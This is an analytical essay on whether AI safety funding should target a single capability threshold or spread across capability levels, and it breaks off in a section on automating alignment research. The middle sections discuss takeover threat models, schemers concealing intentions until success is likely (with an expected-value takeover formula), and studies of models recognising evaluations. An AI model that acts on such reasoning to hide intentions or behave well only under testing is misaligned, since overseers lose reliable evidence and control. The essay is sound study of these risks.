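# Aiming AI Safety and Governance Work at One Threshold System or at a Range of Capability Levels

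## The choice between one target system and many capability levels

AI safety research is technical work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems act against their developers' intentions. AI governance is related work on laws, company policies and international agreements. Much of the work in both fields concerns systems that do not exist yet, so researchers have to assume a particular level of capability. This assumption matters because a method that suits a chatbot may be useless for a system that can outthink the people checking it. Anyone who funds or does this work therefore decides, openly or by default, which AI systems it is for.

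Planners can take two broad approaches, threshold focus and the spread. Planners who use threshold focus pick a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they expect the risks or the right response to change. They direct most of their effort at the first system to cross it, called the threshold system. Planners who use the spread divide their effort among systems at several capability levels, some weaker than the threshold system and some stronger.

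### A hundred researcher-years

Suppose a foundation can pay for 100 researcher-years (one researcher-year is one person's full-time work for a year) and has to divide them among three bands of AI systems.

- Band A is AI in use today. The money might pay for work on making chatbots harder to trick into helping with crimes, or on rules for reporting accidents.
- Band B is the first systems that can do most AI research unaided. Here it might pay for ways to check research that AI produces faster than people can read it, or for security against the theft of such a system.
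- Band C is systems far beyond human experts. Researchers might look for ways to supervise a machine whose reasoning no person can follow, or design institutions that could survive its arrival.

As an illustration, suppose a funder has 100 researcher-years to allocate. A funder with a threshold focus on the first AI researchers might put 90 into band B and five into each of the other bands. A funder who prefers the spread might put 40 into today's AI, 35 into the first AI researchers and 25 into systems beyond human experts. A funder who thinks that only vastly superhuman systems can do irreversible damage could also take a threshold focus, but put the 90 researcher-years into band C.

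The methods researchers can use this year differ considerably between capability levels. They can test safeguards experimentally on today's AI. For the first AI systems that can do AI research, they have to use weaker systems as stand-ins, and for systems far beyond human experts they have mostly theory and analogy. Work on today's AI therefore has the best evidence, but that evidence helps with later systems only to the extent that the findings still hold at higher capability levels.

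A real foundation would spend the money over several years and change the split as new systems appeared. Even if the split were fixed at the start, the funder would need to estimate, for each band, how likely it is to be the one where things go decisively well or badly, how much a researcher-year achieves there, and how much of that work remains useful in the other bands. Calculating the expected value of each split from these estimates is a separate step.

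### The working vocabulary

A system's capability level is the range and difficulty of the tasks it can complete. The frontier consists of the most capable systems that exist at a given time, released or not. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that AI companies hold internal models stronger than the ones they sell. A funder who looks only at public products may therefore place the frontier too low.

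Timelines are a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated threshold. Two people may give different dates only because they have different thresholds in mind. Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In the funder's example, it determines how much time passes between the first AI systems that can do research and systems far beyond human experts.

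Leverage is how much good a given effort does if a particular scenario happens. Forethought's note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) distinguishes leverage from the scenario's probability. A funder needs both numbers, because a scenario with a 10% chance deserves more effort than one with a 50% chance if the same effort would do more than five times as much good in the less likely scenario.

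Transfer is the degree to which work done for one capability level remains useful at another. If work on today's AI (band A) transferred completely to the first AI systems that can do research (band B), a researcher-year on band A would count in full for band B, and the funder could support work where experiments are easy. If nothing transferred, each band would need its own work.

### Where planners have set the bar

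A planner who wants to aim at one threshold has to choose among candidates that differ in kind as well as in level. The best-known scale is Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", set out in *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The scale grades a system on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, which is how wide a range of tasks it does that well. The comparison group is adults who have the skill in question, so a system writing English prose is compared only with people who can read and write English.

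| Level | Performance bar | Example of a narrow system | Risks that Morris and colleagues link to general systems at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from around 1970 | Misuse by people; tasks done wrongly |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | Misuse by people; tasks done wrongly |
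| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The image generator DALL-E 2 | Economic disruption and job losses |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | Extreme risks, such as an AI that deceives its operators |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Extreme risks; military advantage for the first nation to get there |

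To be rated at a given level as a general system, an AI must meet that level's standard on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It may do much better on some tasks. Morris and colleagues rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as Emerging overall, although it already wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level. They chose not to specify what share of tasks counts as "most". They grade autonomy, the degree to which people let a system act alone, on a separate scale.

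*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's safety plan, one of the fullest that an AI company has published. Its reference point is Exceptional AGI, the fourth level, defined as a system at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The novel risks of superintelligence are left to future work. The level serves as an illustration because, according to the paper, different harms need different capabilities, so nobody can pinpoint one level at which all the risks will emerge. The plan rests on approximate continuity, the assumption that general capabilities will not leap ahead while computing power and research effort grow gradually. If that is right, developers can prepare for what could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, test the preparations as they go,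 and postpone the rest. Progress could still be fast under this assumption, because if AI speeds up research, many small steps could follow one another within months.

Automated AI R&D is a narrower threshold, at which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems, without human labour. Because it concerns only this work, a system could meet it and still be poor at diplomacy. Planners single it out because of the feedback it might start. Shah and colleagues consider it plausible that automated research would yield more AI systems and more efficient ones, which would in turn do more research, so that progress keeps accelerating and people have very little time to notice and fix problems. Band B in the funder's example begins slightly below this threshold, since systems that do most AI research unaided may still need people for the rest.

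The philosopher Toby Ord defines his threshold by AI's effects on the world. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* he asks when AI will bring changes on the scale of civilisation. He would count, for example, AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He reserves the term transformative AI for systems past this point. He chose this threshold because such a system would disrupt plans due to produce results after it arrives, so most plans need to produce them before then. Whether a system meets this kind of threshold depends on more than the AI. Its ability to take over, for example, would presumably also depend on how many copies were running, what they had access to and how well people had defended their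 computers and institutions, so the same model might meet the threshold only if people had been careless.

Superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, is the highest of the candidates and corresponds to the top level in the table. Morris and colleagues point out that such a system might also do things no human can, such as decode thoughts from brain signals. Someone who treats superintelligence as decisive will put the 100 researcher-years into band C and want methods that do not depend on a person understanding the system's work.

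AI could reach these thresholds in different orders. If AI becomes good at programming and machine-learning experiments early, automated AI R&D could arrive well before a system reaches the 99th percentile in most other skills. A system might also be able to take over before it is superintelligent, since great strength in a few areas could perhaps be enough. So two funders can both practise threshold focus and fund quite different research.

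Morris and colleagues argue against picking a single endpoint. One of their six principles is that a definition of AGI should describe the path toward it. Their model is the levels of driving automation, which let regulators discuss a car with lane-keeping separately from one with no driver. As the table shows, they expect the risks to change from level to level. Some risks shrink, because an Expert system makes fewer of the mistakes that trouble users of a weaker one. They also think the order in which skills arrive could matter for safety, for example if a system masters chemical engineering before it acquires sound ethical reasoning. This supports spreading at least some effort across levels, because a plan for the fourth level would overlook dangers that appear at the second. But it doesn't establish how large those dangers are, so a funder who thinks the fourth-level risks are a thousand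 times worse could accept this argument and still concentrate on that level.

### One system, several bars

AI abilities develop unevenly, so a current system can pass one threshold and fall short of another. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026, along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes its safety tests. The company rates dangerous abilities against two thresholds, High and, above it, Critical. *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities. It rated Astra High for AI self-improvement but found that Sol fell short of that threshold. A planner who considers hacking ability decisive would therefore count Sol as past the threshold, while one waiting for automated AI R&D would still place it in band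 A.

Outside evidence supports the cybersecurity half of this. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed the attack in all 12 runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A set-up error had given the models more access to internal systems than the testers intended, though no login credentials, so the result provides little evidence about whether GPT-6.2 Astra could have got in from outside.

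Performance on AI research is much more uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's own estimates of how often its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) succeed without help. By October they completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users. OpenAI concludes that humans are still central to the research process.

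Invention seems even harder for them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents tried to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. These early results cover a single technique and predate GPT-6.2. Together with OpenAI's figures, they suggest that in the autumn of 2026 AI could do a large and growing share of the routine work of AI research, but much less of the original work that makes a project worth doing. Band B had not begun, though parts of it were clearly visible.

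Some researchers conclude from this unevenness that there is no threshold to aim at. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out their objection that if a system writes expert code but fails at elementary physical reasoning, no single quantity is rising towards a threshold, and nobody agrees how to add up the separate abilities. The same review answers that if AGI means expert performance at all tasks, the definition stays coherent however unevenly abilities develop, and such a system has not yet reached AGI. But this definition gives planners little guidance, because a system ahead of people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what makes up the other 20%. The domains are also not independent. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which divides cognition into ten domains, finds that AI systems often use strengths in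 one area to compensate for severe weaknesses in another, which can make them look more rounded than they are.

A narrower threshold, such as "does AI research without people", avoids part of the problem because it leaves out most human abilities and a developer can check it against real projects. But even with this threshold, the success rates of 79% and 25% come from the same line of work.

### Walking into the cloud

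Ord accepts that terms such as AGI are vague but defends them by comparing them to the idea of a cloud on a mountain. Hikers climbing through the cloud first notice a faint haze, which gradually thickens until they can see less than ten metres ahead, and later thins out again. They cannot identify the step at which they enter or leave the cloud, yet they are certainly inside it for a while and certainly above it afterwards. The idea of the cloud is useful to them throughout, because they use it to prepare, roping themselves together for poor visibility and packing cameras for the view.

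Ord compares AGI to a cloud and superintelligence to the clear air above it. He infers that a vague threshold helps people plan from a distance but is much less useful once they are close. He thinks the AGI threshold has already become hard to place. An article in *Nature* argued in February 2026 that the frontier systems of the day should count as AGI. Ord would set the bar somewhat higher, but he agrees that the matter is debatable.

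Evaluators have also found it hard to tell whether models have crossed a threshold for automated AI R&D. The AI company Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for the risks of automated R&D. With access to the company's non-public data, the evaluation nonprofit METR examined how Anthropic had assessed its models of 15 July 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but it finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. This uncertainty remained months after the models were built.

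A plan focused purely on one threshold depends on identifying the first system to cross it. When the threshold is unclear, people may not recognise that system until later, and their preparations might sit unused while they argue about definitions. Planners can still act without certainty by targeting a range of capability levels around the threshold and starting precautions early. The wider that range, the more the plan resembles one that spreads work across many capability levels.

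### Nearcasting

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed answering the main strategic questions about transformative AI, even if it is still distant, on the assumption that it arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. By transformative AI he means, roughly, AI that can automate scientific and technological progress. He named the method "nearcasting", a play on "nowcasting", in which a pollster estimates who would win an election held today, which is easier than predicting the winner on the actual day.

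In his own nearcast, Karnofsky asks what an imaginary AI company, Magma, should do if its leaders have good reason to think they could build transformative AI within about a year. They would train it much as developers trained models in 2022, by rewarding behaviour that human judges approve of across a wide variety of tasks. Magma can hold a system back for six to 24 months for safety without a rival releasing a similar but less safe one in the meantime. Little else in the world has changed.

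He gives several reasons for working this way. A concrete scenario gives people a starting point for asking how the real future is likely to differ. If transformative AI comes soon, the assumption will be roughly true, and thinking done beforehand will be more valuable because there will be little time to think once events begin. People can also repeat the exercise every few years and learn from how the answers change. However, he raises the concern that humans reason badly about hypothetical futures, and he expects any nearcast to look silly in some respects afterwards.

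The method favours a single target because it assumes that the world on the eve of transformative AI looks like the world now. Under that assumption, no long series of intermediate systems has caused disasters of its own, prompted new laws or given defenders better tools, and Band A is adjacent to the threshold system. The scenario has one company, one system and one decision about whether to deploy it, so a funder who reasons from it will naturally put nearly all of the 100 researcher-years into work on that system. Karnofsky notes that his assumptions together imply a very fast takeoff, that reality will probably differ on this point, and that he starts with a few high-stakes decisions because they are easier to picture than a long run of smaller ones. Concentration on one system is an assumption of the nearcast, so a funder cannot use the result as evidence that concentration is right.

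Anyone repeating the exercise in late 2026 would have to start from different conditions, including models rated Critical for cybersecurity and faster progress at one AI company. METR estimates that the company is improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the gain probably due to AI itself, as Boston 25 News reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A company in Magma's position would therefore be building its threshold system with help from the systems just below it.

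## The argument that the decisive step cannot be tested in advance

A company that builds its threshold system with help from slightly weaker ones can also study how those fail. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that such lessons may not carry over to the one step where people most need them. They conclude that nobody should build superintelligence under present conditions. A planner who expects someone to build it anyway can use the same argument to support threshold focus. If one step decides everything and no earlier system can stand in for it, most of the effort should go into that step.

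### Before and after

The book's online *Resources for Chapter 10* define the task as getting useful work out of a superintelligence reliably and without catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares think the central difficulty is the gap between the time before an AI could defeat humanity and the time after. Their argument has five premises.

1. At some point AI will be able to take control from humanity if it tries. This could be one system or many acting together.
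2. Before that point, people survive an AI's failures, so they can correct it and learn from what went wrong.
3. After that point they can't, because an AI with the wrong goals would resist correction and win.
4. An AI that can win has an option that no earlier AI had, and testers can't reproduce that situation without really giving it the option.
5. Nobody understands AI well enough to predict, from how systems behave without the option, how they or their successors will behave with it.

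It follows that safety methods have to work the first time, on a system nobody has tested them on, and that success with weaker systems is poor evidence that they will work.

The book's online material illustrates premise 4 with a co-worker called Bob. Suppose people test whether Bob would be a safe dictator of their country by first making him mock dictator of a town. He behaves well, but he knows the townspeople can still throw him out, so his behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

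Premise 5 depends on the state of the science. Engineers sometimes get a machine right the first time in conditions they could not reproduce on the ground, as with some space probes, but they have strong theories to rely on. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers have nothing comparable, because training grows a system whose workings its makers can't read. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they accept that training can make an AI seem friendly in situations like those it trained on, but doubt that the friendliness would last once the AI has invented new technology and created new options for itself.

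The argument doesn't require sudden progress or a single dominant AI. It also leaves open the capability level at which the decisive point arrives, because that depends partly on how well people have defended themselves. A funder who accepts all five premises still has to guess whether the point arrives with the first automated researchers (band B) or with systems far beyond human experts (band C).

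A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the book's thesis unproven. The reviewer says the thesis depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system. The critics below mostly focus on the last of these.

### One shot or many

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, replied to the book in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. He agrees that AI won't be safe just because its makers mean well. He mainly objects that the book's view is "binary" while reality is much more continuous. The book separates crafted systems from grown ones, but Barak argues that Microsoft Windows also grew over decades into something nobody fully understands, and people can still use and shape it. The book also separates today's AI from superintelligence,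 but Barak expects different skills to pass human level at different times, with no single moment when AI as a whole does.

Barak concludes that people will get many chances. If humanity does fail, he expects it to have "had many shots and missed them all". He argues that society will have AI assistance by the time dangerous systems arrive, which should strengthen both its defences and its safety research. He also expects failures to become more severe gradually. Today a failure might mean that hidden instructions in a document trick an AI into leaking private data. Between that and a failure that kills everyone, he expects a long series of intermediate ones, for example as AI hacking ability rises from the level of a top expert to that of a top team and then a leading state.

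The best-known rejoinder is a comment under Barak's review, evidently by Yudkowsky, since Barak's reply refers to "your book" and another commenter discusses what "Eliezer thinks". He writes that the gap lies between failures people can observe and learn from and a failure that "kills the observer", and that moving gradually from one to the other does not remove the need to generalise across the gap. This is a fair reading of the argument, because none of the five premises is about speed. Even if AI improved only slightly each day, there would still be a first day on which it could win, and nobody would have tested a safety method on an AI in that position.

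Barak therefore has to reject something other than a sudden jump, and he rejects premise 5, that earlier behaviour is a poor guide to later behaviour. A commenter asked him how researchers could learn about a separate problem D by solving problems A, B and C. Barak answered that they face a chain of problems, A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, and only ever have to generalise from the first *n* to the next. He concedes most of premises 1 and 3. When the same commenter asked whether AI would ever be able to take over, he granted that once AI is deeply embedded in infrastructure, the models could do unlimited damage, possibly including extinction, if they all turned malicious at once.

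Such a chain helps only if researchers can see the failures along the way. Suppose a safety method has a 95% chance of still working each time AI becomes one step more capable. If developers notice and repair every failure before they go on, the only risk they can't correct is the 5% risk at the last step, to a system that can win. But if AI systems hide their failures during the last ten steps, developers repair nothing. If the steps are independent, the chance that the method survives all ten is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, even though the steps are no larger than before.

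Another commenter considers schemers, which are AIs that pretend to share their developers' goals while pursuing others. Suppose schemers can reliably conceal their intentions above capability level X but can take over only at a much higher level Y. Researchers can then catch and study them only below X, but their methods have to work at Y. The schemers they catch may also be unrepresentative, because an AI that is bad at hiding its intentions probably differs in other ways from one that is good at it.

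Barak finds it unlikely that an AI would hide its intentions until a later model could take over. The AI would have to hide them perfectly while still failing at other tasks. It would also have to care only about taking over the world, identify with future models and wait several generations for one of them to act. He expects that a tendency to act covertly would change gradually between generations, so people would see it well before superintelligence.

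A gradual rise in an AI's capability can produce a sudden change in its behaviour. Suppose an AI would gain *G* from a successful takeover and lose *L* from a failed one, both compared with behaving well, and that an attempt succeeds with probability *p*. The expected gain exceeds the expected loss if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means that *p* must exceed *L*/(*G* + *L*). An AI that stands to lose nine times what it could gain will therefore wait until its chance of success exceeds 90%. If that chance rises smoothly from 85% to 95%, its best choice changes from behaving well to attempting a takeover, and testers who saw it behave well at 85% would have had no warning.

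But the same formula also supports Barak. AIs with different goals would have different values of *G* and *L*. One that stands to lose only a quarter of what it could gain would try at any chance of success above 20%, so it would usually fail and alert everyone. Barak similarly complains that the book treats an AI's goals as all-or-nothing, so that no signal appears until the takeover. His case is stronger if many AIs with different goals are in use, and weaker if there are only a few similar systems that share the same goals and would each be content to let a later one win.

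The essay *Continuity Assumptions* treats intuitions about gradual and sudden change as one of the few main sources of disagreement in AI safety. It contrasts a true jump with a very steep slope that looks like a jump from a distance. A steep slope gives researchers intermediate systems to study, but this helps only if they have time to study them before the next ones arrive.

Barak also calls the book's view anti-empirical, because any success with current systems would count as evidence from "before". He asked what evidence from current AI would change his critics' expectations. One commenter answered that models should almost never fail at safety-relevant tasks within their abilities. For instance, they should never delete whole codebases or lie in their written reasoning. Full human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019, would also count. The commenter said this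 would change their expectations substantially but probably not their overall view. That only partly answers the charge, but the standard is reasonable, because a method that fails in easy cases gives little reason to trust it in hard ones.

### Improving safeguards with each model

Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, gives a more practical argument that developers don't have to get everything right the first time. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him as saying, "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models". Developers see how the current model misbehaves, strengthen the safeguards and test them on the next model, which is only somewhat more capable.

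One tool researchers have built for this kind of repetition is the "model organism", a model in which they deliberately produce a particular fault, much as biologists breed fruit flies with a known defect. They can then see how easily the fault arises and whether a remedy removes it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, values model organisms as a way to test and iterate. Progress of this sort led David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, to lower his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress.

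If Leike is right that the next model will closely resemble the last one, premise 5 is false for that model. He doesn't extend this argument to every later model, and he says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman yet. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, goes further. He argues that developers can fail many times and recover, because no new model will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. If he is right, no single new model will reach the point in premise 1, so premise 3 won't apply to any of them. A misaligned model that helped to build its successor might still do lasting harm without such a lead.

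Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds a view close to premise 4, which puts him nearer to Yudkowsky and Soares on this point than his company's incremental approach might suggest. According to Transformer, he thinks problems are particularly likely when AI goes from less powerful than humans to more powerful, because it can then take a radically wider range of actions, including hiding what it does and deceiving people.

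Another objection to the incremental case is that the steps between models may grow. Suppose successive models can handle tasks that take a person one, two, four, eight and 16 hours. The gap between neighbouring models then widens from one hour to eight, so a team that uses each model to help check the next has a harder job every time. But whether the steps grow depends on the unit, because every step in this series is the same size when measured in doublings.

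Neither unit settles the matter, because premise 5 depends on whether people can still tell good work from bad with the previous model's help. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods for extending human oversight to more capable AI have worked better than he expected, but he thinks much will start to break once models are qualitatively very superhuman. Developers can make the steps smaller by testing more often as they scale up, which helps with failures they can see but not with those an AI conceals.

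### Google DeepMind's assumption of continuity

The technical safety plan that Google DeepMind published in April 2025 applies the incremental approach to a whole research programme, but Shah and colleagues accept part of the before-and-after argument. For most risks, they would release a technology in stages, watch for harm and then respond. They reject this for harms that would significantly damage humanity, because nobody can wait for such a harm to happen before responding. Yet precautions taken before there is evidence may be useless or counterproductive. They call this conflict the evidence dilemma. They therefore prepare only for foreseeable capabilities and defer more distant risks until researchers know more about how those would arise.

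The plan targets Exceptional AGI, the fourth of the company's five levels, and covers agents, reasoning models and AI that does the same kinds of AI research as people. It also covers systems with concepts that unaided humans don't easily understand, as long as those systems are only moderately more capable than their overseers. It defers both superintelligence and the risk of AI that edits its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

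They also defer goal drift, in which an AI's goals change because it reasons its way to new concepts while in use. In 2025 they thought AI learned too poorly during use for this to be a near-term danger, based partly on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. They asked developers to keep watching how well AI learns during use so they would notice if the danger became more plausible. AI systems have since become much better at such puzzles, so the decision to defer goal drift needs review.

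Shah and colleagues find it plausible that Exceptional AGI will arrive by 2030, but they treat a broad range of dates as plausible because published forecasts disagree widely and technological forecasts have a poor record. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, with safeguards that developers can put in place quickly whenever they become necessary. This approach favours methods that fit into current training and leaves out foundational research that might take many years, although they think such research is also worth funding. Although the plan targets one capability level, many of its methods should therefore be usable on weaker systems too.

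The deferrals are defensible because of approximate continuity, the assumption that capabilities won't jump sharply while their inputs grow gradually. This assumption allows for some jumps. Developers can cope with a jump if it doesn't take a model from complete inability to reliable success, and if such jumps are rare enough to handle with a reasonable amount of effort. The jump should also be confined to a narrow skill, so that the model's other weaknesses still limit what it can do.

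The evidence for smooth progress is fairly good for broad measures. Shah and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Owen in which aggregate benchmark scores were predictable to within 20 percentage points across a tenfold increase in computing power. They also cite Gadre and colleagues, who predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power the model needed. Progress on single skills is less regular, though a literature search found only a few cases in which a model jumped from guessing to more than 90% correct. Two examples are GPT-3 on mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a test of whether models judge a past decision by its outcome, each involving a roughly tenfold or larger increase in computing power.

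An error of 20 percentage points could be serious for a safety plan. A developer who expected a model to succeed at 50% of some dangerous tasks might find that it succeeds at 70%. A more basic problem is that these studies measure what AI can do, while premise 4 concerns what an AI will do once it has a new option. The 90% example shows how that could change abruptly while every benchmark rises as predicted. Approximate continuity therefore counts against premise 5 much more strongly for capabilities than for motives.

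Shah and colleagues partly make up for this with a second line of defence, which assumes that training has failed and the model is misaligned. They would treat the model like an untrusted employee, restricting its access and monitoring its actions. If this works, it delays the point described in premise 1, because a system with less access must be more capable to win.

This line of defence is also easier to test. Testers can prompt or retrain a model to attempt harm and see whether the safeguards stop it. Because the testers supply the bad intention, they don't have to guess whether the model would form one given the chance. However, their attacks may be weaker than those a stronger model would devise. Developers could still argue that the models of early 2025 could not cause severe harm even if they tried, but Shah and colleagues warned that this argument might soon stop applying.

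### How models recognise tests

Researchers can test part of premise 5 directly by measuring the same failure, or trying the same remedy, on models of different sizes. One failure they have studied this way is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It matters for the before-and-after argument because a model that recognises tests could behave well only during them, in which case its test results would be little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

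*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment on 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model prompts that resembled tests and prompts that resembled ordinary use, and recorded its internal activity at every layer. They used the average difference in activity between the two sets as a "probe", a direction that should separate test prompts from ordinary ones. They tried the probe on 400 other prompts and scored it by the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen test prompt above a randomly chosen ordinary one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

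The distance between this score and 0.5 grew roughly in proportion to the number of model parameters raised to a fixed power (a power law). The researchers concluded that developers could forecast the awareness of larger models from that of smaller ones. If so, this would be a good example of transfer, since developers could use work on small models to judge how far to trust their tests on large ones.

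The result has several weaknesses. The score can't exceed 1, so the distance can't exceed 0.5, and a rising power law must break down before it reaches that limit. The researchers used only the best-performing layer of each model. They also left Alibaba Cloud's Qwen models out of the main analysis because of anomalous patterns that they linked to contaminated training data. Those models didn't become steadily more aware as they grew. And a probe shows only that a model's internal activity differs between tests and ordinary use, not that the model acts on the difference.

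*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports that the power law did not hold when checked on 11 models in three families. In the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the strongest signal either rose and fell or weakened as models grew, and in both families it moved from later layers to earlier ones. Two contamination checks found no sign that the models had memorised the test material. The shift to earlier layers may explain why two of the larger models in the 2025 data, Qwen-2.5-32B and Gemma-3-27B, had their strongest signals at layers 2 and 3. A developer who learned from small models where to look for the signal could therefore look in the wrong layers of a larger one.

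Both studies found that researchers can detect the signal, but they reached different conclusions about how it changes with model size. The 2026 experiment also found that the internal signal and the model's outward behaviour could diverge, in ways that differed between model families. Treating transfer as one number could therefore mislead planners. A finding might carry over from a small model to a large one in the same family but fail in a rival company's model of the same size.

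The way models recognise tests also seems to change as they get larger. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) studied six models from the Gemma 3, Phi-3 and Llama 3 families. They read the models' written reasoning, used probes and traced which parts of a prompt most influenced the result. Smaller models relied mostly on the prompt's format, such as, perhaps, a multiple-choice layout. Larger models often worked out from the context that they were being tested.

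This matters for transfer because a developer who removed the formatting that reveals a test might fool a small model and conclude that the problem was solved. Singh and Chaudhary combined rewriting prompts to remove such clues with adjusting the models' internal activity to suppress the signal that they were being tested. On 200 prompts that had produced strong evaluation awareness, the combination changed the models' behaviour in 70.58% of cases on average, more than either method alone. The result is useful, but behaviour stayed the same in nearly 30% of cases, and the models were all small by the standards of 2026.

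These studies compare models by size, which is only a rough guide to capability because a newer small model can outperform an older large one. The most capable systems also differ from the studied models in training and design, and outside researchers usually can't inspect their internal activity. OpenAI has reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, so overseers cannot assume that monitoring methods will work equally well on a more capable model.

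### Evidence about a step nobody has taken

Even a perfect record of transfer would be limited evidence that a safety method will work at the next step. Suppose a method has carried over through ten generations of AI. If every step has the same independent chance of failure, ten successes are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of up to about 26% per step. Developers would need roughly 300 successes to bring that limit down to 1%, and they will never have 300 generations to observe. They can gather many more observations by testing each model in many situations, but those observations are not independent, because they share the model's peculiarities.

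The calculation also assumes that the next step resembles the earlier ones, but under premise 4, the step that matters most does not. Experiments on weaker systems can reveal which methods fail early and which failures get worse with scale, but they can't test a method in a situation where an AI really can win.

Researchers can try to imitate that situation by staging an opportunity, for example by letting a model believe that it has escaped supervision. The test is informative only if the model is fooled. Evaluation awareness therefore matters for premise 4 as well as premise 5, because a model that is better at recognising tests will be harder to fool. If awareness doesn't rise steadily with size, as the 2026 results suggest, staged tests may remain useful for some capable models. But developers would have to check this for each model, and checking would be hardest for the models that hide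 their awareness best.

A record of successful predictions would be better evidence against premise 5 than a record of successful safeguards. Before training a new model, researchers could predict which safety methods will fail on it, how, and how often, and then check. If they were right repeatedly, including about models from other companies, they would have something closer to the strong theory that lets engineers succeed on a first attempt. The power law of 2025 was a modest prediction of this kind, but it did not hold when researchers checked it on other model families nine months later.

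## Aiming at the first AI that can do safety research

According to the before-and-after argument, people will have to use methods on superintelligence that nobody has tried on it, but AI systems might be able to help them. If people can make one AI system that is both trustworthy and good at safety research, it can help them make its successor safe, and the successor can help with the one after. Present work then only has to get people to the first such system. A funder who accepts this handover argument would put most of the 100 researcher-years into band B, the first systems that can do most AI research, and leave most of the work on band C to those systems.

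### Leike's minimal viable product

Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed the plan in March 2022 in "A minimal viable product for alignment", a post on his blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. A minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that customers will find useful. Leike's equivalent is an AI system aligned just well enough to speed up alignment research, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work much faster and try many more ideas at once. People would judge its proposals, which Leike thinks is often easier than coming up with them.

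OpenAI took up the plan the following year. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team that Leike led with Ilya Sutskever, which gave itself four years to align superintelligence. The team planned to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research at a human level, then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) gives the main reason to prefer this route. A safe human-level AI researcher should be no harder to build than a safe superintelligence. So if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the researcher, which would then save them time. But they might be able to build only the researcher. Carlsmith used to ask how hard the whole problem would be for humans working alone, and he now thinks that was the wrong question.

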